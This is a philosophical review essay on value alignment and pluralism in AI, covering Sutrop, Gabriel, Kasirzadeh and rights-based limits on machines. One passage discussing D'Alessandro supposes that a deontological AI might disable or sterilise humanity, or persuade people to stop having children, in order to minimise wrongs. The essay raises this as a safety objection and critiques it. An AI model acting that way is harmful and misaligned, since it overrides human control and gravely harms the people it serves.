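Even if free choice and the lottery are both defensible, the AI system still has to assign the children to schools before September. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises this problem for anyone trying to build pluralism into a machine. A utility function ranks any two states of the world, whereas pluralists deny that a complete ranking exists. A designer could keep separate scores for liberty and equality and discard any plan that another plan beats on one score without losing on the other. This would remove the officials' plan but leave at least two others. To choose between them, the system needs a hidden weighting, an arbitrary tie-break or a human decision every time. Written principles don't avoid the problem, since something must decide which principle comes first in each case.

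*The Specification Trap* treats arbitrary tie-breaking as giving up on value alignment. That seems too harsh. If a city must choose between two acceptable plans, it wrongs nobody by tossing a coin. A vote would be better still, though it would then matter who may vote.

Sutrop asks "which values or whose values" AI should follow, but mainly answers the first part. She argues about which values people can defend and recommends seeking agreement, but she doesn't say who has to agree or what to do if they don't.

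Gabriel begins with this problem. He thinks that even someone who had discovered the true moral theory could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone. Building that theory into powerful AI would impose it on them. He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles and considers three options.

The first is an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights. One person may support them because they believe life is sacred, and another because these rights promote welfare. Human rights also have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But people agree most about rights against harm, which rule out some actions but give an AI system little guidance on what to aim for. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support.

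People can also agree on words but disagree about what they mean. Gabriel cites Anna Jobin and colleagues, who surveyed 84 documents on AI ethics and found convergence on five principles, including justice and privacy, but large differences in how people interpreted them. Private companies had produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were under-represented.

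Gabriel's second procedure comes from the philosopher John Rawls. People imagine choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society or their own moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, that they might want it to benefit the worst-off most. In the school case, a parent who didn't know whether she was rich might choose the lottery. But a parent who believes strongly in free choice could object that the veil hid the conviction she most wanted to act on.

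The third procedure is social choice, which combines people's actual views. A machine could do this continuously, for example by summing preferences as Russell suggests, or people could discuss and vote on principles. Voting can make the result legitimate, because people have endorsed it themselves. It can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose that the city adds a plan to send each child to the nearest school, and that three equally large groups of parents rank the plans like this:

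- Group A: free choice, lottery, nearest school
- Group B: lottery, nearest school, free choice
- Group C: nearest school, free choice, lottery

Free choice beats the lottery by two groups to one, the lottery beats the nearest school by two to one, and the nearest school beats free choice by two to one. Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking violates at least one condition that seems reasonable.

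Sutrop's argument and Gabriel's procedures complement each other. If the parents voted to bar immigrants' children, it would be hard to object on purely procedural grounds. Gabriel sees this danger and warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, since people in the past accepted serious injustices. Sutrop offers a reason to rule out barring the children before anyone votes, and a vote could then settle what her argument leaves open.

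Haynes and Honenberger point out that procedures are controversial too. Some communities trust tradition or divine command more than public debate, so a designer who insists on deliberation has already taken a side. A pluralist could extend Sutrop's view of values to procedures and say that several are defensible and some, such as letting one company decide in secret, are not. But somebody would still have to choose among the defensible ones, and Gabriel admits that voting on how to vote may lead to a regress.

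### Building pluralism into AI

Since Sutrop wrote, researchers have begun to treat pluralism as a design problem. Companies commonly train chatbots on people's judgements of which answers are better. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that this method targets average preferences and obscures legitimate differences. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which cites Berlin and Kekes, argues for systems that reflect a range of values instead.

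This work doesn't always separate pluralism from relativism. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes the core premise of pluralistic alignment as the idea that there isn't one "correct" set of human values. Sutrop and a relativist could both accept that premise, but they would disagree about whether any set is incorrect.

Haynes and Honenberger describe three ways to design for pluralism. A system can give several answers and say that people disagree, it can let users steer it towards different outlooks, or developers can build separate systems for particular communities. These methods work better for advice than for decisions that bind everybody. A chatbot can tell one family what a Catholic might say about ending life support and another what a secular doctor might say, but a city can't give the same school place to two children because their parents hold different theories of justice.

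Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, found that much of this research is not based on a theory of pluralism. Kasirzadeh separates two levels of decision. At the first, developers decide what counts as a value, whom to ask, how to measure the answers and how to resolve conflicts. At the second, they need to justify why each of those choices is legitimate. Developers tend to leave this second level implicit, and Kasirzadeh warns of "pluralistic washing", in which they include a variety of views without facing the harder questions.

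Kasirzadeh's second level is close to what Sutrop asks of the guidelines. It identifies where developers should give a reason but does not supply one. Haynes and Honenberger go further by saying when pluralism should stop. They would fall back on monism or an agreed procedure where pluralism threatened values such as "non-harm" or "basic dignity", and they doubt that a nuclear command system should act on several incompatible values at once. They have good reason to want a decisive answer in such cases, since hesitation could be catastrophic, but they don't explain why dignity should be among the values that set the limit, which is the question Sutrop put to the European Commission.

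## Agreement on what AI must not do, and how the article has been cited

Sutrop looks to what people reject for limits on what they may vote for. She writes that alignment should begin with "seeking agreement on negative values", which include both what people do not want to lose and what they do not want to happen. She makes this proposal conditional on people sharing their expectations of morality.

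Sutrop expects agreement on what AI must not do because there are "fewer choices about what is morally wrong" than there are ways to live a moral life. Taken literally, this is doubtful. A strict utilitarian thinks that every action except the best available one is wrong, including buying a concert ticket with money that could have bought mosquito nets. Most Kantians see nothing wrong with the ticket. The two disagree about which actions are wrong about as much as they disagree about which are permissible, because an action is permissible exactly when it isn't wrong. Still, both would say that torturing a prisoner for fun is wrong in all but the most contrived cases. Sutrop needs only the weaker and more plausible claim that people with different moral theories agree on clear cases like this.

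### Her examples of clear wrongs

Sutrop says that people should be able to condemn slavery, sexism, racism and Nazism. She also mentions female circumcision, racial or gender hatred, disparagement of minorities and abuse of animals. She doesn't say what a machine must not do. Her examples are meant to show that some answers to moral questions are wrong, but they don't establish that people agree on which ones.

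Slavery is Sutrop's best example of an agreed wrong. It denies slaves things that every human needs, and almost all governments now forbid it. But many societies accepted it for centuries, so a list of agreed wrongs drawn up in 1700 might well have left it out. People also still disagree about what counts as slavery, such as whether it includes making prisoners work for pennies an hour.

Few people defend Nazism by name, but that agreement does little to settle what an AI system should refuse to do. Suppose a government asks a system to compile a register of everyone who belongs to a religious minority. Some people who condemn Nazism would see the register as a step towards it and others would see it as ordinary record-keeping, but the system still has to either compile it or refuse.

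Some people openly defend female circumcision, and may regard it as a religious duty or a condition of marriage. Sutrop's explanation that such people want power or lack imagination hardly fits a mother who went through it herself and arranges it for her daughter. She knows what it is like, and may fear that nobody will marry the girl otherwise.

A critic could still reason with this mother, because both expect a custom to be good for the girl. Sutrop's condition is useful here, since shared expectations give people something to argue from. But those expectations can't be what makes the practice wrong. If objectivism is true, cutting a girl would be just as wrong if the mother and the critic shared no expectations. The condition therefore belongs to step 7, which is about agreement, not step 6, which is about truth.

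The example of animal abuse fits Sutrop's account badly. If the function of morality is to satisfy human needs, it is unclear why a calf's pain should matter. She could say that people who are cruel to animals become cruel to one another, but that wouldn't cover a barn where a machine handles the calves and nobody is watching. She can't rely on agreement either. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) observe in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* that global consensus does not currently protect animals, except perhaps from torture in some countries. To keep this example, Sutrop would have to extend morality's purpose to all creatures that can suffer, and accept that many people don't yet agree with her.

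*Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* openly assumes a consensus about some basic values, while granting that people disagree about how to resolve conflicts between them. A little evidence comes from Anna Jobin's survey of AI ethics documents. Bajgar and Horenovsky report that 60 of the 84 documents included non-maleficence, the principle of not doing harm. But 60 also included responsibility, so these documents don't suggest that people agree more readily on prohibitions than on positive principles.

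Developers have to decide whether to follow truth or agreement when the two conflict. In *Upholding human dignity in AI*, Machidon argues for moral reasoning over consensus and presents Gabriel as an advocate of consensus. But Gabriel also thinks AI may need built-in constraints against oppressive practices that a society widely supports. Sutrop's proposal works well for slavery, where most people now accept what she takes to be true. She doesn't say what developers should do about female circumcision, where they would have to overrule some of the people whose agreement she wants them to seek.

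### Gaps, conflicts and rewordings

Even a perfect list of prohibitions would leave most choices open. For example, a hospital might have one kidney and two suitable patients, a woman of 30 who has waited a year and a man of 60 who has waited five. An AI system that must not sell organs or discriminate by race could still choose either patient. It could also do nothing and let the kidney spoil without breaking a rule against killing.

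Sutrop's strongest reply is that alignment should start with negative values but go beyond them. Hospitals can forbid the sale of organs without a complete theory of fairness, and the ban removes some of the worst options. A company could meet Gabriel's minimalist conception by choosing a plausible scheme of values on its own, whereas Sutrop wants people to seek agreement. Her version is harder to achieve, but people would have more reason to accept the result.

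Prohibitions can also conflict. Suppose people agree that AI must not spread contempt for minorities and must not suppress political speech. If a candidate gives a speech full of contempt for a minority, an AI system that picks clips for a news site breaks the first rule by showing the speech and arguably breaks the second by leaving it out. *The Specification Trap* raises the same problem for written principles in general.

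Courts regularly deal with such conflicts. Bajgar and Horenovsky explain that neither free speech nor privacy takes precedence in advance, so judges weigh them in the circumstances of each case. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, can never be overridden. A pluralist can accept this arrangement, because a judge can reach a binding decision without claiming to have found a common measure. But under this arrangement, people can agree on both rules and still disagree about the candidate's speech.

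Sutrop doesn't say whether her prohibitions should be absolute. If they are, she has to explain why they can't be weighed against other values, just as she asked the European Commission to explain why dignity can't be. She could reply that no value wins every conflict, but that some ways of treating a person, such as enslaving them, are never justified by what others would gain.

A harder objection to answer is that anyone can reword a positive duty as a prohibition. "Feed the hungry" becomes "do not let people starve". People who disagreed about the duty will disagree about the prohibition too, because only the wording has changed.

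A machine can obey a genuine prohibition, such as one on stealing food, by doing nothing, but it can't prevent starvation that way. Bajgar and Horenovsky draw a similar line between negative rights, which protect people from interference, and positive rights, which entitle them to something. Sutrop's negative values instead concern what people do not want to happen. They therefore include many positive values, because people don't want starvation to happen, and if they don't want to lose their privacy, they value privacy.

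The difference matters for an AI system that trades grain. Most people would agree that it must not destroy food or block an aid shipment. But if famine must not happen, the system may have to sell grain at a loss to a hungry region, and people will disagree about who should pay. Sutrop would do better to ask what AI must not do than what must not happen if she wants to keep the advantage she sees in negative values. Famine would then drop off the first list, even though food is among the most basic human needs. This is a difficulty even if the list is only a beginning, because people still have to decide what goes on it.

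### Negative human rights as limits on machines

Bajgar, from an engineering department, and Horenovsky, from a law faculty, describe in more detail how a system of prohibitions might work. They would start with widely accepted negative rights, such as the rights to life, property and security of the person. An AI system could pursue any goal its owner gave it, but only within these limits. They call the proposal minimalist in Gabriel's sense and say developers may need to add suitable positive goals.

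They count a behaviour as complying with human rights if a court or similar body would judge that it does. The AI system learns to predict such judgements from sources that include past cases, statutes and human feedback. The European Court of Human Rights alone supplies more than 60,000 judgements. Before acting, the system estimates how likely its plan is to violate a right and how serious the violation would be. It rejects plans that are too risky and counts smaller risks against the plans that remain.

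One way to do this is to subtract a penalty from the system's reward. If R is the most reward the system could ever earn from its task, and p is the probability of a violation at which it should always hold back, Bajgar and Horenovsky set the penalty at:

penalty = R / p

For example, a delivery robot earns 100 for arriving on time and 80 for arriving late. It can be on time only by cutting through a playground, where it might hit a child. If p is 1%, the penalty for hitting a child is 100 / 0.01 = 10,000. When the chance of hitting a child is 1%, the expected penalty is 100, which cancels the reward for arriving on time, so the robot takes the road and arrives late. When the chance is 0.1%, the expected penalty is only 10, so the shortcut is worth 90 and the robot drives through the playground.

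Most parents would object. The developer could set p at one in a million, which raises the penalty to 100 million. The robot would then take the shortcut only if the risk were below one in five million. Bajgar and Horenovsky say that the tolerable risk should be extremely low but not zero, because almost every action carries some risk and the robot would otherwise never move. So people who agree that robots must not run over children still have to agree on how much risk to tolerate.

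Bajgar and Horenovsky rely on an overlapping consensus, as Gabriel's first procedure does, and make no moral argument for human rights. They think that even authoritarian governments don't want dangerous AI "autonomously violating human rights in their streets". This is probably true of a robot that goes out of control, but a government may feel differently about a system that tracks dissidents on its orders. Agreement therefore seems easier to reach about accidents than about intended harm. The proposal also sets aside military and other security uses, including some of those that worry Sutrop most. She warns that non-democratic countries outnumber democratic ones and that somebody will always be trying to build destructive AI.

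Sutrop might also object to leaving the moral questions to courts, since she complains that working groups on AI have reduced ethics to law. But the two proposals could complement each other, because courts can apply a prohibition to cases nobody foresaw, and Sutrop's appeal to shared needs gives people a way to criticize bad rulings.

### Whether prohibitions would make AI safe

The philosopher William D'Alessandro doubts that giving AI rules against harm would be enough to keep people safe. D’Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, discusses deontology, the family of moral theories built on duties and prohibitions instead of on good consequences. Many deontologists hold that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. This sounds cautious, but it can lead to an alarming conclusion:

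1. Anyone who has a child causes a person to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a harm, and causing pleasure is a benefit.
3. A harmful act is permissible only if its benefits are far greater than its harms.
4. The benefits of life to the child are not far greater than the harms.
5. So it is wrong to have children.

Most people would take this as a sign that one of the premises is wrong, probably the third. D'Alessandro worries that people can't count on an AI system to have the same common sense. A system that accepted the argument might expect humans to use it later to help create vast numbers of new beings. If it wanted to commit as few wrongs as possible over its whole existence, it might disable or sterilise humanity first. Even a system that refused to use force might try to persuade people to stop having children, and it might be very good at persuasion.

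This argument is a stronger objection to some versions of Sutrop's proposal than to others. If "suffering" is on the list of things that must not happen, the surest way to prevent it is to eliminate everyone who could suffer. A rule against enslaving people doesn't have this problem, and people could also add human extinction to the list. Forbidding specific acts is therefore safer than telling a powerful machine to minimise a general evil.

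But adding a few absolute bans to a moral theory doesn't guarantee safety either. D'Alessandro points out that a ban on any action with some chance of causing serious harm would rule out virtually everything. If a ban applies only above a certain level of risk, a system may have to choose between two forbidden actions, such as one that kills a thousand people and one that kills everybody. Bajgar and Horenovsky's penalties could handle this choice, since they rise with the severity of the violation, but they don't resolve D'Alessandro's other objection that any risk threshold will be arbitrary.

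D'Alessandro accepts that some moral rules may produce safe behaviour, and he thinks there are excellent reasons to want AI to behave morally in many situations. His argument counts against treating a list of prohibitions as sufficient, which Sutrop doesn't do. It also gives her a reason to test the list before anyone relies on it, since even a rule everyone accepts may have unwanted consequences.

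### Citations of the article

In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence, Value Alignment and Rationality* (2022), Bekenova, Müürsepp and colleagues discuss the suggestion that people who can't agree on a positive system of values might agree on what to avoid, which closely matches Sutrop's proposal. They don't name the source there, but Peeter Müürsepp must have known of Sutrop's work, because she thanks him for encouraging her to write her article. Bekenova and colleagues accept that people may follow the suggestion but also want to keep the positive approach in focus. They have a point, since an AI tutor could avoid ever insulting or misleading a child and still teach her nothing. They also doubt there will ever be a final solution, and expect people to keep adjusting machines to human minds indefinitely.

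McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) cite Sutrop in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*. They reviewed 172 papers, mostly from a search of computer science publications up to November 2023, and analysed 85 of them in full. A single coder labelled passages by topic and grouped the topics into six themes. Sutrop's article supplied the second-largest number of passages on the theme of why researchers work on value alignment and how they approach it. This count reflects how much the coder judged she had written about the theme and doesn't measure her influence.

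McKinlay and colleagues cite Sutrop for the division between technical and normative problems, the view that alignment needs several disciplines, and the warning that developers neglect the normative question. Their review supports this warning better than she did, because they found that normative research was comparatively rare and mostly stayed at a high conceptual level. However, they included only papers tagged as computer science, so they probably missed a good deal of philosophy.

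They inaccurately cite Sutrop as one of three sources for the claim that virtue ethics is "very difficult to implement". Her objection is that virtue ethics has trouble giving reasons for actions, which would still be a problem if it were easy to implement.

*Alignment*, an online list of ten readings and films on human values and data science, also recommends the article alongside Gabriel's, but does not discuss it.

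### Her 2023 slides

Sutrop cited the article on 11 October 2023 at a science policy conference in the Estonian parliament, where she was by then a member. In her slides, *Väärtused ja eetilised valikud uute tehnoloogiate arendamisel* ("Values and ethical choices in developing new technologies") (Sutrop, 2023), she repeats the technical and normative challenges and Russell's three principles. She states that aligning technology with values presupposes social agreement on important values and preferences. She doesn't mention negative values.

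This seems to depart from her 2020 view that it was unrealistic to expect agreement on what people really want. She now also says society must agree on preferences, although she had criticized Russell for relying on them. If alignment requires agreement on positive values and people can't reach it, alignment is impossible.

The two statements are compatible if she means different kinds of agreement. In 2020 she was writing about humanity and its ultimate ends, whereas in parliament she was talking about what a society needs to settle before it uses a technology. In her slides, she gives the example of a health database that receives medical data automatically, though people can close off certain kinds of data. Sutrop describes this as ranking health above autonomy. A parliament can settle such a question by passing a law, even if many citizens would rank the two values the other way.

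The slides are too brief to prove a change of mind. But on this reading they fill a gap in the article, because a society that has agreed on what AI must not do still has to decide what AI should do, and can decide that politically without everyone sharing the same values.
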